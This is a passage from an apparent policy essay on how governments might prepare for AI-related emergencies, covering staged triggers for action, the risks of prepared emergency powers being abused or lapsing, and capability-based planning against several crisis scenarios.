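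An AI trigger can be split into stages in the same way. After a first test result, CISA might call its contractors and check its list of utilities. If a second team confirmed the result, the government might release money for equipment. Officials would order utilities to disconnect systems only if criminals seemed likely to have the model. Each step costs more than the last and needs better evidence, so a mistaken first result would waste little. But the extra stages take time, and they would be a poor choice if the warning time were only two or three weeks.

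### Prepared powers that are abused or expire

Emergency powers that are easy to use are also easy to misuse. Since the 1950s, American presidents' staffs have kept secret draft orders for nuclear war and other disasters. Related papers show that early versions would have allowed censorship and the detention of people the government considered dangerous. The government does not appear to have released any of the drafts, so neither Congress nor the courts can easily object to them in advance.

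Congress could prepare AI powers openly by publishing the conditions for using them, requiring a written finding and letting courts review it. Improvised powers, such as the one behind the letter on Claude Fable 5, carry the same danger with fewer limits. If the conditions had been published, Anthropic would at least have known what it had to fix.

An expiry date is another common protection against abuse, but a power can lapse before anyone needs it, as the Defense Production Act's main powers may have. The main duties in the draft Great American AI Act would end after three years. Yearly renewal, as with TSA's pipeline directives, can keep a power in force, but someone has to remember to renew it.

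### Preparing for the wrong crisis

Plans built around one scenario can fail when a different crisis arrives. Pandemic flu topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a virus, as happened with COVID-19. AI makes this problem worse because experts disagree widely about which dangers will come and when. Britain's classified risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years.

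Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, a method that defense planners have used for decades. Planners first prepare abilities that would help in many scenarios, then add some that matter only in the worst ones. For example, an up-to-date list of whom to call at every water utility would help against an AI-enabled cyberattack, a storm or sabotage, whereas a directive drafted for one company's equipment would help only if attackers targeted that equipment.

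The pilot's top priorities hardly changed from one decision rule to another, so officials could perhaps start before they agree on which threat is most likely. Britain already has a suitable process in its National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 examined all 23 of the government's response capabilities and, for the first time, had critics look for weaknesses in the results. But it has no set of AI scenarios, and no department is responsible for working out what AI crises would require.

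The method depends on the scenarios planners choose. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind a 2007 American list of capabilities involved terrorism, and agencies kept using the list after the threats had changed. The method can also lead planners to favor general abilities, such as coordination, over a particular vaccine or sensor that takes years to develop. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not cover when to act, so a government that adopted it would still need triggers for using what it had prepared.
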